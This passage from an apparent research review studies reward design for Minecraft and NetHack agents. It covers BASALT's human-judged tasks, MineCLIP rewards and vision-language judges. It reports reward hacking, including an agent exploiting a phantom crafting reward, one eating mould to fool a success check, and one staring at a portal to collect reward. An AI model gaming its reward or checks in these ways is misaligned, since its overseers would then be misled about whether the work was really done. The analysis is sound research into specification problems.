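For an expert agent, $V$ is large and the trick is a waste of time. A beginner that has never used a crafting table has a $V$ close to zero, so it does better with whichever method works more often. If the trick works three times as often, real crafting earns more only when $V$ exceeds 2. To reach that, the agent must earn at least the rewards for a wooden pickaxe and a full set of cobblestone, plus part of the reward for a stone pickaxe.

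Dharna and colleagues give much the same explanation for why some agents abandon the shortcut. Once an agent carries out the later steps often enough, taking the shortcut earns it a small immediate reward but a much lower total, so it stops. Playing as intended always earned more total reward than the shortcut, but an agent near the start of the chain had no way to discover this.

### Which run was affected

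VPT's reinforcement learning runs started from several different policies. According to Dharna and colleagues (2026), the agent exploited the rewards in the run that started directly from the general clone, but not in the run that started from the early-game model. The appendix of the 2022 VPT paper has extra results for the early-game model without its penalty for drifting, and for a comparison with the house-building clone, but neither set shows which run was affected. The 2026 account is therefore the only evidence on that point, and the earlier paper doesn't contradict it.

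Accounts differ on how far that run got. Dharna and colleagues write that it failed to learn even what it needed for a wooden pickaxe. Baker and colleagues report that an agent trained from the same starting point learned everything up to iron ore and furnaces, with an average reward of about 13.

The earlier figures are more reliable because they are measurements from the run and are consistent with each other. Without a pickaxe, an agent can legitimately earn at most 4 points, for logs, planks, sticks and a table. False crafting could raise that score, but it can't have produced iron ore, because no recipe in the game makes it. Mining iron ore takes a real stone pickaxe, so an agent that regularly collected it must have progressed beyond the wooden pickaxe.

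The 2026 account may describe an early stage of the run, or a different run that started from the same clone. A phantom furnace could also explain why the run in the 2022 paper stopped at smelting, just after the furnace, since the agent would collect the reward for a furnace and have nothing to smelt with. Baker and colleagues offered another explanation, that the general clone was too unlikely to smelt iron even with everything it needed. Neither paper reports a test that would decide between these two explanations.

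### Why the early-game model escaped

The researchers hypothesize that the early-game model was more likely to gather and craft properly, so it earned reward from real crafting before it could learn the trick. In the inequality, this would mean its $c_r$ was higher from the start.

Before any reinforcement learning, the early-game model had a modest advantage over the general clone. It made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks, though these figures are for a larger version of each model than the one used for reinforcement learning. The general clone averaged 0.19 crafting tables an hour, so the early-game model made about one every two hours. The early-game model showed no new skills beyond the crafting table. Its advantage is enough to make the hypothesis plausible.

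The early-game model began as the general clone, so it had also been trained on everything in the general clone's data, including people using furnaces. Dharna and colleagues describe it as trained only on the first few minutes of play, which makes the contrast sound sharper.

Each model also had only one training run, so which of them found the trick first may have been luck. The most informative experiment, which neither paper reports, would be to close the loophole and retrain the general clone. If it then made iron pickaxes, the faulty reward had been holding it back, but if it still stopped at the furnace, the original explanation would be more plausible.

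### When a faulty reward looks like hard exploration

VPT's item rewards were meant to solve an exploration problem, and in the early-game run they did. In the run from the general clone, the same rewards seem to have created a small misspecified goal of having a crafting table in the inventory by any means. This could be mistaken for an exploration failure, because the agent earned less total reward than in the other run and rarely or never obtained the later items, as would also happen if it hadn't found the next step.

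Starting episodes partway through the task might not have exposed the problem. An agent given a real crafting table at the start might well have learned to make a pickaxe, which would have suggested that its only difficulty was reaching that point. Comparing the number of table rewards with the number of crafting events recorded by the game would have been more revealing. If an agent collects the reward in most episodes but the game records hardly any crafting events, the agent is being rewarded for something else.

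Dharna and colleagues describe a similar problem in NetHack, a dungeon game whose goal is as clear as obtaining a diamond in Minecraft but even harder to reach. Researchers usually train agents on the game's score, because rewarding only a completed quest gives the agents nothing to learn from. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters and didn't try to go deeper.

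A second NetHack case shows that a program's check for success can also fail. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The check registered success in 40 percent of a new agent's episodes, far more than for earlier agents, but the new agent had rarely left the first level. Instead, it looked for a yellow mould there and ate it, which made its character hallucinate. Monsters then changed their appearance at every step, and the check registered success when one next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle. Earlier agents had never found this loophole. The new one had an extra reward, derived from a language model, that made it better at exploring, and the researchers suspected that this was how it found the loophole. A reward that was safe with earlier agents may not be safe with one that explores better.

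There are several ways to repair VPT's reward, each with a drawback. The reward could depend on the game's record of crafting events, which the phantom table doesn't trigger. But the agent would then earn nothing for a table or tool it found in a village, although finding one is a legitimate way to get it. Alternatively, the reward could cover only items that no recipe produces: logs, cobblestone, iron ore and diamonds. The trick can't fake these, and the agent normally needs a working tool to get any of the last three. But an agent with a log would then have to make planks, sticks, a table and a pickaxe and dig its first stone before it earned anything more. If each of these five steps had a one-in-ten chance of success, the average wait for that stone would rise from about 50 episodes to 100,000.

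## Competitions judged by people: caves, waterfalls, animal pens and houses

In 2021 and 2022, the organisers of the BASALT competition (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) set four Minecraft tasks and supplied no reward for any of them. Contestants got a few sentences of English describing each task and recordings of people doing it. Human judges then watched videos of the agents and decided which had done better. One of the four tasks is building a village house, and the other three help to show why agents fail at it.

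### Four tasks described in English

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reprints the instructions that contestants received in 2022. The table's last column gives the average length of the recordings that experienced players made.

| Task | What the agent must do | Time limit | Average for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a natural cave and end the episode inside it | 3 minutes | 60 seconds |
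| MakeWaterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains, then take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes | 84 seconds |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen next to a village house, with at least two animals of one kind inside | 5 minutes | 119 seconds |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the style of the village without harming it, then spin around to show it | 12 minutes | 391 seconds |

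Minecraft has no camera, so the agent's view when it ends the episode counts as its picture. Agents ended an episode by throwing a snowball in 2021 and by pressing Escape in 2022.

According to the instructions, the house need not copy its neighbours exactly, and the organisers prefer slight deviations within the same style. A program that scored a new house by its resemblance to the old ones would therefore rank an exact copy too high.

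Contestants could use almost any method, including scripts and their own rewards. The rules were much looser than in the diamond competitions, whose organisers banned built-in knowledge of the game. The main restriction was that contestants could not use the simulator's hidden state. AIcrowd, which hosted the competition, gives the distance to a tree and the types of block all around the agent as examples. The reward programs in *Auto MC-Reward* would have broken this rule because they read the distances to nearby blocks. Training for all four tasks together could use at most four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback, as team KAIROS notes in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021).

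### Why the organisers left out the reward

Shah and colleagues object that training treats a written reward as the "single source of truth" about good behaviour, when it is only evidence of what the designer wants. Rohin Shah, the lead organiser, links this in his newsletter to a common argument about AI risk that current systems treat their specifications "as definite and certain" even though these are usually wrong in some way.

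The organisers' remedy is learning from human feedback, in which an agent gets several kinds of evidence, such as recordings, comparisons between two attempts, and corrections. In one of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to buy her a diamond necklace without realising that she would then be unable to pay her rent. A human assistant would probably check with her first. Nobody can list in advance every situation in which an assistant should check, but an AI assistant could learn from people when they would check.

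Shah and colleagues also wanted a fairer test of such methods. Researchers often hide a game's score from the agent during training, then check whether it scores well anyway. In many games this is a weak test, because ordinary play already pushes the agent toward the goal. Atari players who don't play properly tend to get stuck or die, so agents trained only on curiosity reach high scores. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent that received the same reward at every step still reached about a third of an expert's score, because staying upright and scoring well go together. Nothing in Minecraft similarly pushes a player to build a house, so an agent has to get that goal from people.

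### From pairs of videos to a rating

For each comparison, a judge watched two agents attempt the same task from the same starting point in the same world, and chose the better one or called a draw. The organisers turned these judgments into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for rating players of competitive games.

TrueSkill keeps two numbers for each agent $i$, an estimate $\mu_i$ of its skill and a measure $\sigma_i$ of how uncertain that estimate is. It assumes that an agent's performance in any one video is its skill plus some luck, whose spread is $\beta$. Leaving draws aside, the chance that a judge prefers agent $i$ to agent $j$ is then

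$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{c}\right), \qquad c = \sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the judge does prefer $i$, the estimates change to

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{c}\,v, \qquad \mu_j \leftarrow \mu_j - \frac{\sigma_j^2}{c}\,v.$$

The factor $v$ depends on how surprising the result was. It is about 0.06 when the favourite wins from $2c$ ahead and about 2.4 when an agent wins from $2c$ behind, so the upset moves the ratings some 40 times as far. An uncertain rating also moves further than a settled one. Each result shrinks both uncertainties, and a draw pulls the two estimates together. Milani and colleagues preferred TrueSkill to the Elo system used in chess partly because Elo does not track uncertainty.

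To combine the four tasks, the organisers took each agent's rating $x$ on a task and computed

$$\frac{x - m}{\max(s, 1)},$$

where $m$ is the average rating on that task and $s$ is the standard deviation between agents. They then averaged the results. The 1 in the denominator matters when all the agents do about equally well. Without it, dividing by a tiny $s$ would blow up meaningless differences.

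These scores are relative, so an agent that finds no caves can still get a high score if the others are worse. The organisers warn against comparing scores from different years.

### A bet against hand-written rules

When the organisers announced the competition, Shah argued in an online discussion that if people who work on AI safety believe reward functions are hard to write, they should be able to name tasks where anyone is free to write one and still fails. BASALT was his attempt to name such tasks.

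He was less confident about heuristics, which are hand-written rules for choosing actions rather than scoring them. He thought it plausible that the four tasks were simple enough for heuristics, even if most real tasks are not. He still bet against them, except that a designer might succeed by spending a great deal of time on the rules. Even then, he thought training on demonstrations would have been faster.

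One participant objected that he could imagine solving the waterfall task without any machine learning, with a massive amount of work. Hand-written solutions might do well on tasks this simple and still be useless for something like following arbitrary instructions in English. Shah agreed this was possible, but said the organisers had already looked for ways to solve their candidate tasks by hand and had dropped a couple that seemed solvable that way.

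The two parts of the bet concern different problems. A programmer who writes a reward by hand has to define in code what makes a waterfall good. Scripting the task avoids this, since the programmer only has to code the steps for making a waterfall and can judge the result by looking at it.

### The 2021 winners

About 300 people registered in 2021, and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports the final scores. The baseline is an agent that the organisers trained by behavioural cloning on the recordings.

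| Team | House | Animal pen | Waterfall | Cave | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.06 | 0.15 | 2.81 | −0.23 | 0.67 |
| obsidian | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 1.07 | 0.61 |
| NotYourRL | 0.03 | 1.59 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Baseline | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.43 | −0.26 | −0.21 |

KAIROS combined learned parts with hand-written ones. The team trained a network on about 82,000 images labelled by people to recognise twelve kinds of scene, such as caves, mountains, water and animals. A second network learned how to move around from the recordings, with every action except movement removed. The agent also estimated its own position from its actions and the game's walking speed. A hand-written program used this information to choose which part of the task to do next, and scripts carried out what the team couldn't get the agent to learn. In the cave task, for example, a script threw the snowball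 as soon as the first network detected with high confidence that the agent was inside a cave.

KAIROS won because of its waterfall score. Its scores on the other three tasks average slightly below zero, and on caves it barely beat the baseline. The team also won a prize for the most human-like agent, based on separate comparisons in which judges looked only at behaviour and ignored whether the agent succeeded.

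Obsidian used hardly any knowledge of the game. Its method, IQ-Learn, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that trains a single network to estimate the value of each action. This network implicitly contains both a reward and a policy. The agent learned from the recordings and from practice in the game. It also had a memory, which helped it swim, because swimming requires repeating one action for a long time. On the waterfall task, the memory let it stay nearby and end the episode after pouring the water, while agents without a memory tended to wander off.

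NotYourRL tried to learn a reward from comparisons between short clips. The team ran out of time to collect human judgements, so it wrote rules to label the clips automatically. The rules ranked clips of people above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80 percent accuracy on every task, but training the agent with it brought no visible improvement, so the team submitted an agent trained only to imitate people.

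The 80 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can predict such labels by recognising smooth human movement, without learning what a pen or a waterfall is for. These labelling rules are also the closest thing to a hand-written reward in any of the winning teams' work.

The house scores contain almost no information, because they run only from −0.12 to 0.18 across all ten teams and the baseline, while the uncertainty in a single agent's rating was typically about 0.7. Even obsidian's lead of 1.33 over the baseline on caves is modest, because the uncertainty in the difference between two such ratings is about 1. Shah and colleagues think a second round of judging might well have ranked the top three in a different order.

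The missing reward also left contestants without a quick way to tell whether a change had improved their agent. AIcrowd ran a public leaderboard on which visitors and contestants compared videos, but it collected too few comparisons, and its ranking was completely different from the final one.

### The 2022 competition

In 2022 contestants could start from VPT, a model already able to move around and explore. The organisers also recorded two people and an agent that pressed keys at random, all on the same test worlds, to provide high and low reference points for the scores.

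| Player | House | Animal pen | Waterfall | Cave | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.34 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 2.52 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 2.28 | 2.52 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.17 |
| GoUp | 1.11 | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| voggite | −0.18 | −0.20 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Baseline | −0.42 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.43 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.41 | −0.32 | −0.35 | −0.36 |
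| KABasalt | −0.31 | −0.41 | −0.23 | −0.57 | −0.38 |
| Random | −1.16 | −1.14 | −1.29 | −1.80 | −1.35 |

(The text of the 2022 retrospective gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, which matches neither the average of its task scores nor their sum of 2.91.)

GoUp noticed that in all four tasks the agent walks around, looks for a target and then does something there. A version of VPT did the walking. Networks trained on about 26,000 hand-labelled images detected caves, animals, mountain tops and flat ground, and scripts did most of the rest. To build a house, the agent first found a spot that looked flat, tested it by taking a few actions and checking how the picture changed, and levelled the ground if necessary. It then ran fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors, using straight lines in the image to keep facing the right way.

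UniTeam's agent used VPT to convert the current situation into a list of numbers, searched the recordings of human play for the most similar situation, and repeated what the player had done there. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps. Voggite's team improved the cloning baseline by giving rare but important actions more weight.

KAIROS and KABasalt came closest to what the organisers had hoped for, because both tried to learn a reward from people's comparisons of agents' attempts. They scored slightly below the cloning baseline, but the advisers gave them research prizes. Their low scores are weak evidence about whether the idea can work, since KABasalt spent much of its effort on getting VPT and the reinforcement learning software to run together, and each team had to train for all four tasks in four days on one old graphics card.

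#### A diamond shovel as the warm-up

The organisers added an introductory task for newcomers, ObtainDiamondShovel. It uses a milestone reward like the one in the diamond competitions, plus 2,048 points for making a shovel from the diamond. VPT could already find diamonds, so the long-unsolved diamond task had become a way to learn the software.

An agent's score was its best result in 20 episodes. This measure is generous, because an agent that finds diamonds in about 20 percent of episodes, as VPT does, has about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one in 20 attempts. Taking the best result also removes the milestone schedule's bias towards caution. A policy that always stops at an iron pickaxe scores 547 points, while one that finds diamonds in a quarter of its episodes almost always scores at least 1,571.

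### How the bet turned out

Scripts were not enough in either year, and to that extent Shah was right. In 2022 GoUp's average was still 1.44 below the weaker of the two people's averages. Learning from demonstrations wasn't enough either, and in 2022 it did much worse than the mixture of scripts and learning. In 2021 the mixed approach and pure imitation finished too close to tell which was better.

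The scores on individual tasks are more informative than the averages. In 2022 GoUp's largest lead was on the house task, where it scored 1.11 and no other team scored above 0.04. It lost only on the cave task, which involves no building. The scripts helped most with long sequences of actions that an agent would be unlikely to learn, as X3's script had with crafting in the diamond competition. They helped less with recognizing whether a dark area was a cave.

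GoUp's and KAIROS's agents were only partly hand-written. Both depended on people labelling tens of thousands of images, so much of their ability to recognise caves and flat ground came from human feedback. Neither team reports how many hours the work took, so nobody can check Shah's exception, that a designer who put in enough effort to succeed with rules would have done better to train on demonstrations.

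None of the winning teams submitted an agent that relied on a hand-written reward. That fits the bet, although teams may have avoided reward functions for other reasons, such as the amount of computation reinforcement learning needs, given the four-day limit.

### What the judges were asked

Milani and colleagues published the material from the 2022 competition as BEDD, the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset. It contains 13,928 videos of people doing the four tasks, with the keys they pressed, totalling 26 million frames or 361 hours. (The retrospective gives the total as over 600 hours of recordings, but 26 million frames at 20 per second is 361 hours.) It also contains 3,049 comparisons by 65 judges, covering 17 players: thirteen teams, the cloning baseline, the random agent and two people, both among the dataset's creators.

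The organisers recruited the judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Judges needed a strong record on the site and a score of at least 65 percent on a quiz about Minecraft, and they had to justify each choice in at least 100 characters. The organisers threw out 417 answers as careless. The whole exercise cost $14,849, or nearly $5 for each comparison they kept.

Besides choosing the better player, judges answered more specific questions. For the house, they said whether each player had harmed the village. They then compared the two players on seven points:

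- the location of the house
- how much the structure resembled a house
- unnecessary blocks
- the use of the right materials
- the match with the village's style
- the look of the house
- how human the player seemed

For the cave task, the judges said whether each player had found and entered a cave. They also compared how well the players searched, noticed caves in view and realised that they had succeeded.

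Some of these qualities would make bad rewards on their own. An agent rewarded only for avoiding harm to the village, for example, could score well by standing still. Milani and colleagues expect a random agent to do poorly on everything except avoiding harm, because an agent that achieves nothing also does little damage.

#### Agreement between judges

Milani and colleagues don't report how often judges agreed. The closest figure is the share of draws, which was 28 percent for caves, 31 percent for waterfalls and 44 percent for both pens and houses. In 2021, when the judges came from a small pool of contractors, it was 80 percent. The change of judges may explain part of the drop.

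Two judges who both call a pair of videos a draw agree with each other, so the share of draws doesn't measure disagreement. That share also depends on which players are compared, and the organisers deliberately chose pairs that would settle the most uncertainty, which tends to favour close matches. To measure agreement, they would have had to show the same pair of videos to several judges and count how often the answers matched. The ratings show only that judges agreed on large differences, since both human players came out far ahead of every agent on every task.

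#### What the judges responded to

Milani and colleagues suggest using the dataset to calculate which specific answers best predict a judge's overall choice, but they don't publish such a calculation. They do compare a few agents on individual qualities. GoUp made waterfalls nearly as often as people did, but fell short of them on everything else, including the choice of location and the picture. A check for falling water would have passed GoUp and missed most of the difference that the judges saw.

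The judges' written justifications give a few more hints about how they chose. One judge preferred a player that had built a house from the wrong type of block, apparently because the other player hadn't built anything that could be called a house. Another judge compared two players that had both failed to make a waterfall, and chose the one that could navigate the mountain.

That second answer shows an advantage of comparisons over a success check. A check would return 0 for both failed attempts, but a person can still say which was better. If an agent could train on such answers, it would have something to learn from long before its first success. But an agent may also get a high rating for wandering competently without making a waterfall.

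### What a low score shows

The low house scores in 2021 are weak evidence that houses are hard to specify, because the difficulty of building a wall would have been enough to explain them and the judges could barely tell the entries apart.

A script handled the walls and doors in GoUp's 2022 entry, so the remaining gap of about 1.2 points between it and the two people may have more to do with style and location. But misplaced pillars could equally account for some of the gap, and only the judges' specific answers could separate the two causes.

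The cave task comes closer to isolating the problem of specification, because it requires no building and, according to Milani and colleagues, all the 2022 agents could find their way around. The best agent still scored 0.56, against 1.94 and 2.52 for people. The judges found GoUp reasonably good at searching for places likely to have caves, and the organisers suspect that it failed mainly at recognising a cave. An agent that walks past a cave or stops in a shallow hollow has much more trouble identifying what counts as success than reaching it.

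Even in the cave task, the difficulty of exploring is hard to separate from the difficulty of specifying the goal. Recognising a cave in a small picture is partly a problem of vision, and an agent that understood the goal perfectly could still run out of its three minutes before finding one. A researcher could test this directly by training the same agent twice, once from recordings alone and once with an added reward from a program that reads the map of blocks and detects caves. The competition's rules forbade such a program, so the test would have to be run outside the competition. If the second agent did far better, the first had lacked a clear goal, but if both did equally badly, the difficulty would lie in seeing or searching.

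### What demonstrations add, and what imitation misses

In the diamond competitions, the reward defined success, and recordings helped agents to achieve it. In BASALT, the recordings also had to convey the goal. The contestants could read the English instructions, but agents like obsidian's never saw them and learned about waterfalls only from recordings of people making them.

Shah and colleagues report that the 2021 cloning baseline for the waterfall task learned to walk up to waterfalls, presumably to take pictures of them, but seldom made one. People spend most of the task climbing around the mountains, and pouring the water takes only a moment. In the 2022 recordings the average attempt lasts about 1,680 steps, so if a player empties the bucket once, that action is about 0.06 percent of the data. Behavioural cloning counts every step equally, so a policy that predicts all the walking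 but never pours any water scores very well, even though a person would say it had failed the task.

The baseline also had no memory. AIcrowd points out that an agent without memory can hardly tell whether it made the waterfall it sees or found it. The view of a natural waterfall looks just like the end of a successful recording. This is an example of the ambiguity in inferring goals from behaviour, since the recordings fit "make a waterfall" and "go and look at one" almost equally well.

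The cave task depends on the decision to stop, which is rarer still. A player ends each episode once, after about 1,200 steps on average, and that key press provides most of the information about what counts as being in a cave. Obsidian's agent tended to stop too early, so the team let it end an episode only when its confidence passed a threshold. KAIROS scripted this step instead of training the agent to learn it.

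Stopping is also an unreliable label for success. BEDD counts a recording as successful if the player ended it by hand, without dying or running out of time. By that measure, people succeeded in 95 percent of episodes, but one of those successes is a cave search that lasted under two seconds, probably because of a misclick. In 67 other recordings, a player found a cave but explored it and looked for more instead of stopping. An agent rewarded for BEDD's definition of success could earn the reward in every episode by pressing Escape on its first step.

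Most of the fixes relied on a person to identify the moments that mattered. Voggite's team marked certain actions as turning points, such as emptying the bucket, after which the agent should climb down and take a picture of the waterfall. AIcrowd suggested a similar method that none of the three winning teams of 2021 tried. A person would watch the agent's attempts, find a moment when it stood in a good place for a waterfall, and tell it that it should have made one there.

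## Learned judges as rewards for tasks without a success check

A learned reward can replace a missing success check only if its training data contain information about what people want. Dreamer 4's reward model lacked this information because its labels came from the game's records of events such as making a furnace. It learned to recognise those events on screen, but a program could already check for them. Two other sources of training data can supply goals that are not defined by a program. One is video paired with text, which teaches a network to judge how well a clip fits a written instruction. The other is comparisons in which a person, or a language model in a person's place, picks the better of two attempts.

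### MineCLIP and the match between a clip and a sentence

Fan and colleagues trained a reward model called MineCLIP on video and text because about half of the tasks in their collection, the 1,560 creative tasks, have no success check. They wrote 216 of these themselves, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and got the other 302 from GPT-3. Some lack a check only for practical reasons. For example, "Find an ocean" counts as creative because the simulator doesn't record where the oceans are, and searching the whole world for one would take too much computing.

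The training data are 640,000 short clips from narrated YouTube videos, each paired with the words spoken at that moment. To find them, the team searched the transcripts for the names of Minecraft items, blocks and creatures. MineCLIP starts from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to captions. One part of it turns a text $g$ into a list of numbers, another part does the same for 16 frames of a clip $v$, and the similarity of the two lists is a score $s(v,g)$. Training minimises a loss called InfoNCE, which for a batch of $N$ pairs usually takes the form

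$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(v_i,g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(v_i,g_j)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in score count. The loss falls when each clip matches its own words better than the words from other clips. Nobody has to label anything by hand.

This objective includes no measure of success. A player who stands in an empty field and says they plan to build a house produces a matching pair for "house". MineCLIP therefore learns what videos look like when people talk about houses, which is related to what a good house looks like but can differ from it a lot.

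### Turning the score into a reward

During training, MineCLIP looks at the agent's last 16 frames and compares the instruction with several wrong ones. For "shear a sheep", the wrong ones might include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". This gives a probability $P_G$ that the clip shows the right task. With $N_T$ instructions in total, the reward at each step is

$$r = \max\left(P_G - \frac{1}{N_T},\, 0\right),$$

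so the agent earns nothing when MineCLIP does no better than guess. The subtraction matters a great deal. Fan and colleagues report that agents milked a cow in 64.5 percent of episodes with it, and in 8.6 percent when the reward was simply $P_G$.

For objects that don't move, paying for the probability itself had an odd result. An agent looking for a nether portal (a gateway to another part of the game) could learn to stare at the portal without going any closer, because the view alone kept earning reward. The team's remedy was to pay for the change in probability,

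$$r_t = P_{G,t} - P_{G,t-1}.$$

Without discounting, these rewards sum over an episode to the final probability minus the initial one, so the agent earns nothing extra by staring. The formula is nearly the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell, except that it doesn't subtract the final probability when the episode ends. The same omission was a flaw in the diamond schedule, but here the leftover final probability is the only part of the reward that defines the task.

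However, the second formula failed on animal tasks. Agents trained with it milked a cow in 7.6 percent of episodes and never successfully hunted one, while agents trained with the first formula succeeded at hunting in 83.5 percent. Fan and colleagues therefore chose a formula for each group of tasks, so they still designed part of the reward by hand.

Early in training, the agents also made MineCLIP's reward worse by jerking the view around, which produced video that looked very unlike human play. The team added a penalty for abrupt changes in the policy's action probabilities to keep the video smooth.

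### Results against hand-written rewards

Fan and colleagues trained agents on twelve tasks, eight of which have a success check. On those eight, every agent received a reward for success, and two of the three versions added guidance towards it. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Success reward only | With MineCLIP added | With a hand-written reward added |
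|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 0.0 | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Hunt a cow | 0.3 | 83.5 | 48.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 0.0 | 12.1 | 52.3 |
| Hunt a sheep | 0.3 | 8.1 | 41.9 |
| Fight a spider | 47.8 | 80.5 | 87.5 |
| Fight a zombie | 8.8 | 47.3 | 49.8 |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 0.0 | 1.6 | 13.6 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The game itself checked for success, so a flaw in MineCLIP could only lower these figures. They are good evidence that a reward learned from video can make exploration easier, because the agent with only the success reward almost never milked or hunted a cow, while the same agent with MineCLIP did so most of the time.

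Fan and colleagues call MineCLIP competitive with the hand-written rewards because a statistical test found no significant difference ($p \approx 0.40$). A test on eight tasks could easily miss a real difference, since some results varied by 40 points between training runs. MineCLIP averaged 37 percent and the hand-written rewards averaged 45 percent, doing more than four times as well as MineCLIP on both sheep tasks. The hand-written rewards for the animal tasks had the advantage of using the exact distance to the animal. They also gave credit for approaching it only when the agent got closer than before, which prevents the back-and-forth loop that *Auto MC-Reward*'s tree reward allowed.

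On the other four tasks, MineCLIP was the only source of reward. The agents found a nether portal in 37 percent of episodes and an ocean in 33 percent, dug a hole in 92 percent and laid carpet in 98 percent. But success was also measured with MineCLIP, so these figures partly reflect how well the agents scored on their own reward.

To justify using MineCLIP as the grader, the team had people pick out 100 successes and 100 failures for each of the four tasks. They measured agreement by the F1 score, which combines the share of claimed successes that are real with the share of real successes that the grader finds. MineCLIP scored between 97 and 100 out of 100 on every task, so it can evidently distinguish a floor with carpet from one without. But clear successes and failures are the easy cases, and these scores are little help in judging how often attempts score well for the wrong reason.

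### Judging houses, without training an agent to build one

None of the twelve training tasks required building a house. The closest was laying carpet inside an existing house, and the experiments did not include crafting.

Fan and colleagues tested MineCLIP as a judge of house-building, using YouTube clips. They labelled 50 clips for each of five harder tasks and mixed them with clips of other things.

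| Task | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Ride a minecart | 95.9 |
| Build a fence | 91.4 |
| Build a swimming pool | 85.0 |
| Build a farm | 78.7 |
| Build a house | 63.7 |

The house result is worse than it looks, because a judge that labeled every clip as house-building would get an F1 score of 66.7 if half of the clips showed it. A simpler version of MineCLIP, which ignores the order of the frames, got 37.4 on houses, below the 52.9 that the original CLIP got without any Minecraft training. People made all of these clips, so no agent had yet been able to exploit the judge. The test also measured only whether the judge could recognize house-building, but a reward for BASALT's village house would have to rank one house above another.

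### Vision-language models as judges

General vision-language models have since become much better judges than MineCLIP. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) collected 3,452 short Minecraft tasks and tested such a judge on 500 videos covering 60 tasks. In the published 2025 version, GPT-4o first writes criteria for the task under six headings, such as progress, use of materials and creativity. It then looks at every thirtieth frame of the agent's video, cites evidence for each heading and gives one of five grades from very poor to excellent. Asking for a score without the criteria worked less well.

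Twenty expert players judged the same videos. The table shows F1 scores for how well each automatic judge predicted which of two attempts the players preferred. MiniCPM and JarvisVLA are open models that the team used in place of GPT-4o.

| Judge | Building | Crafting | Mining | Average over five kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 45 | 44 | 73 | 34.6 |
| MiniCPM | 43 | 80 | 59 | 60.0 |
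| JarvisVLA | 62 | 73 | 84 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 62 | 73 | 84.0 |

GPT-4o's 85 on building is encouraging, but it comes from a favourable selection of pairs. Zheng and colleagues kept only the 236 pairs in which a player had named a winner, and dropped those called a tie or equally bad. BASALT's judges called 44 percent of house comparisons draws. A training algorithm improves a policy through many small changes, so the reward must also judge close cases correctly. The building tasks that the team gave agents, such as a pillar, a snow golem and a waterfall, were also simpler than a house.

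The paper's figure of 91.5 percent agreement is the average F1 score over the six headings. Creativity scored 100 in that test, but when the judge and players graded single videos, their grades correlated least on creativity, at 0.63, compared with 0.78 on progress. Creativity may have scored so high in the first test because players named a winner only when the difference was obvious. Players' grades correlated with each other at 0.69 on creativity and 0.83 on progress, so GPT-4o agreed with players nearly as well as they agreed with each other. Much of its weaker agreement on creativity may come from differences in taste among players.

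The judge's weakness at crafting is a different kind of problem, because crafting has a right answer. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to the small details involved. Frame sampling probably contributes too, since the game runs at 20 frames a second but the judge receives only one frame every 1.5 seconds and misses anything that happens in between.

A judge must also recognise what a build is meant to be. In *Guess the Build*, a Minecraft party game, one player builds something such as a caterpillar and the others guess what it is. *GuessBench* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on 2,000 problems based on real games, and GPT-4o got 34 percent of them wrong. Houses are easier to recognise than most things in that game, and newer models may do better at both tests, so this is only an indirect warning.

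#### Written criteria and human votes

Exact instructions can remove the need for a judge. For *MineCEraft*, Lee, Sidhu and colleagues (2026) had experts write 723 construction instructions for language models, and a program can verify the result of each. The village house is therefore hard to score because of words like "nice" and "in the style of the village", not because it is a construction task.

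Human votes can also be partly rule-based. In *GROOT*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 1,500 comparisons from ten players to rate an agent that imitates a reference video. They gave the players a ranking of outcomes for every task. For a snow golem, the lowest outcome was placing no blocks, followed by placing one kind of block, then two kinds, then finishing the golem. A program could apply most of that ranking, but nobody has an equally simple one for houses.

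Outside Minecraft, *3DCodeBench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.964 between an automatic image-similarity score and human votes on 3D objects that language models made by writing code. The paper concludes that such scores can reliably replace human labels. However, the correlation was calculated from twelve models' overall ratings, and a score can rank models well while often misjudging individual objects. A similarity score also needs a reference image, and the village task has no picture of the correct house.

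In all of these studies, the judges graded finished work. MCU's software can pass its grades to a training algorithm as a reward, but Zheng and colleagues used them to compare four existing agents. Their results show how GPT-4o grades agents that had not been trained to earn high grades from it.

### When an agent trains against its judge

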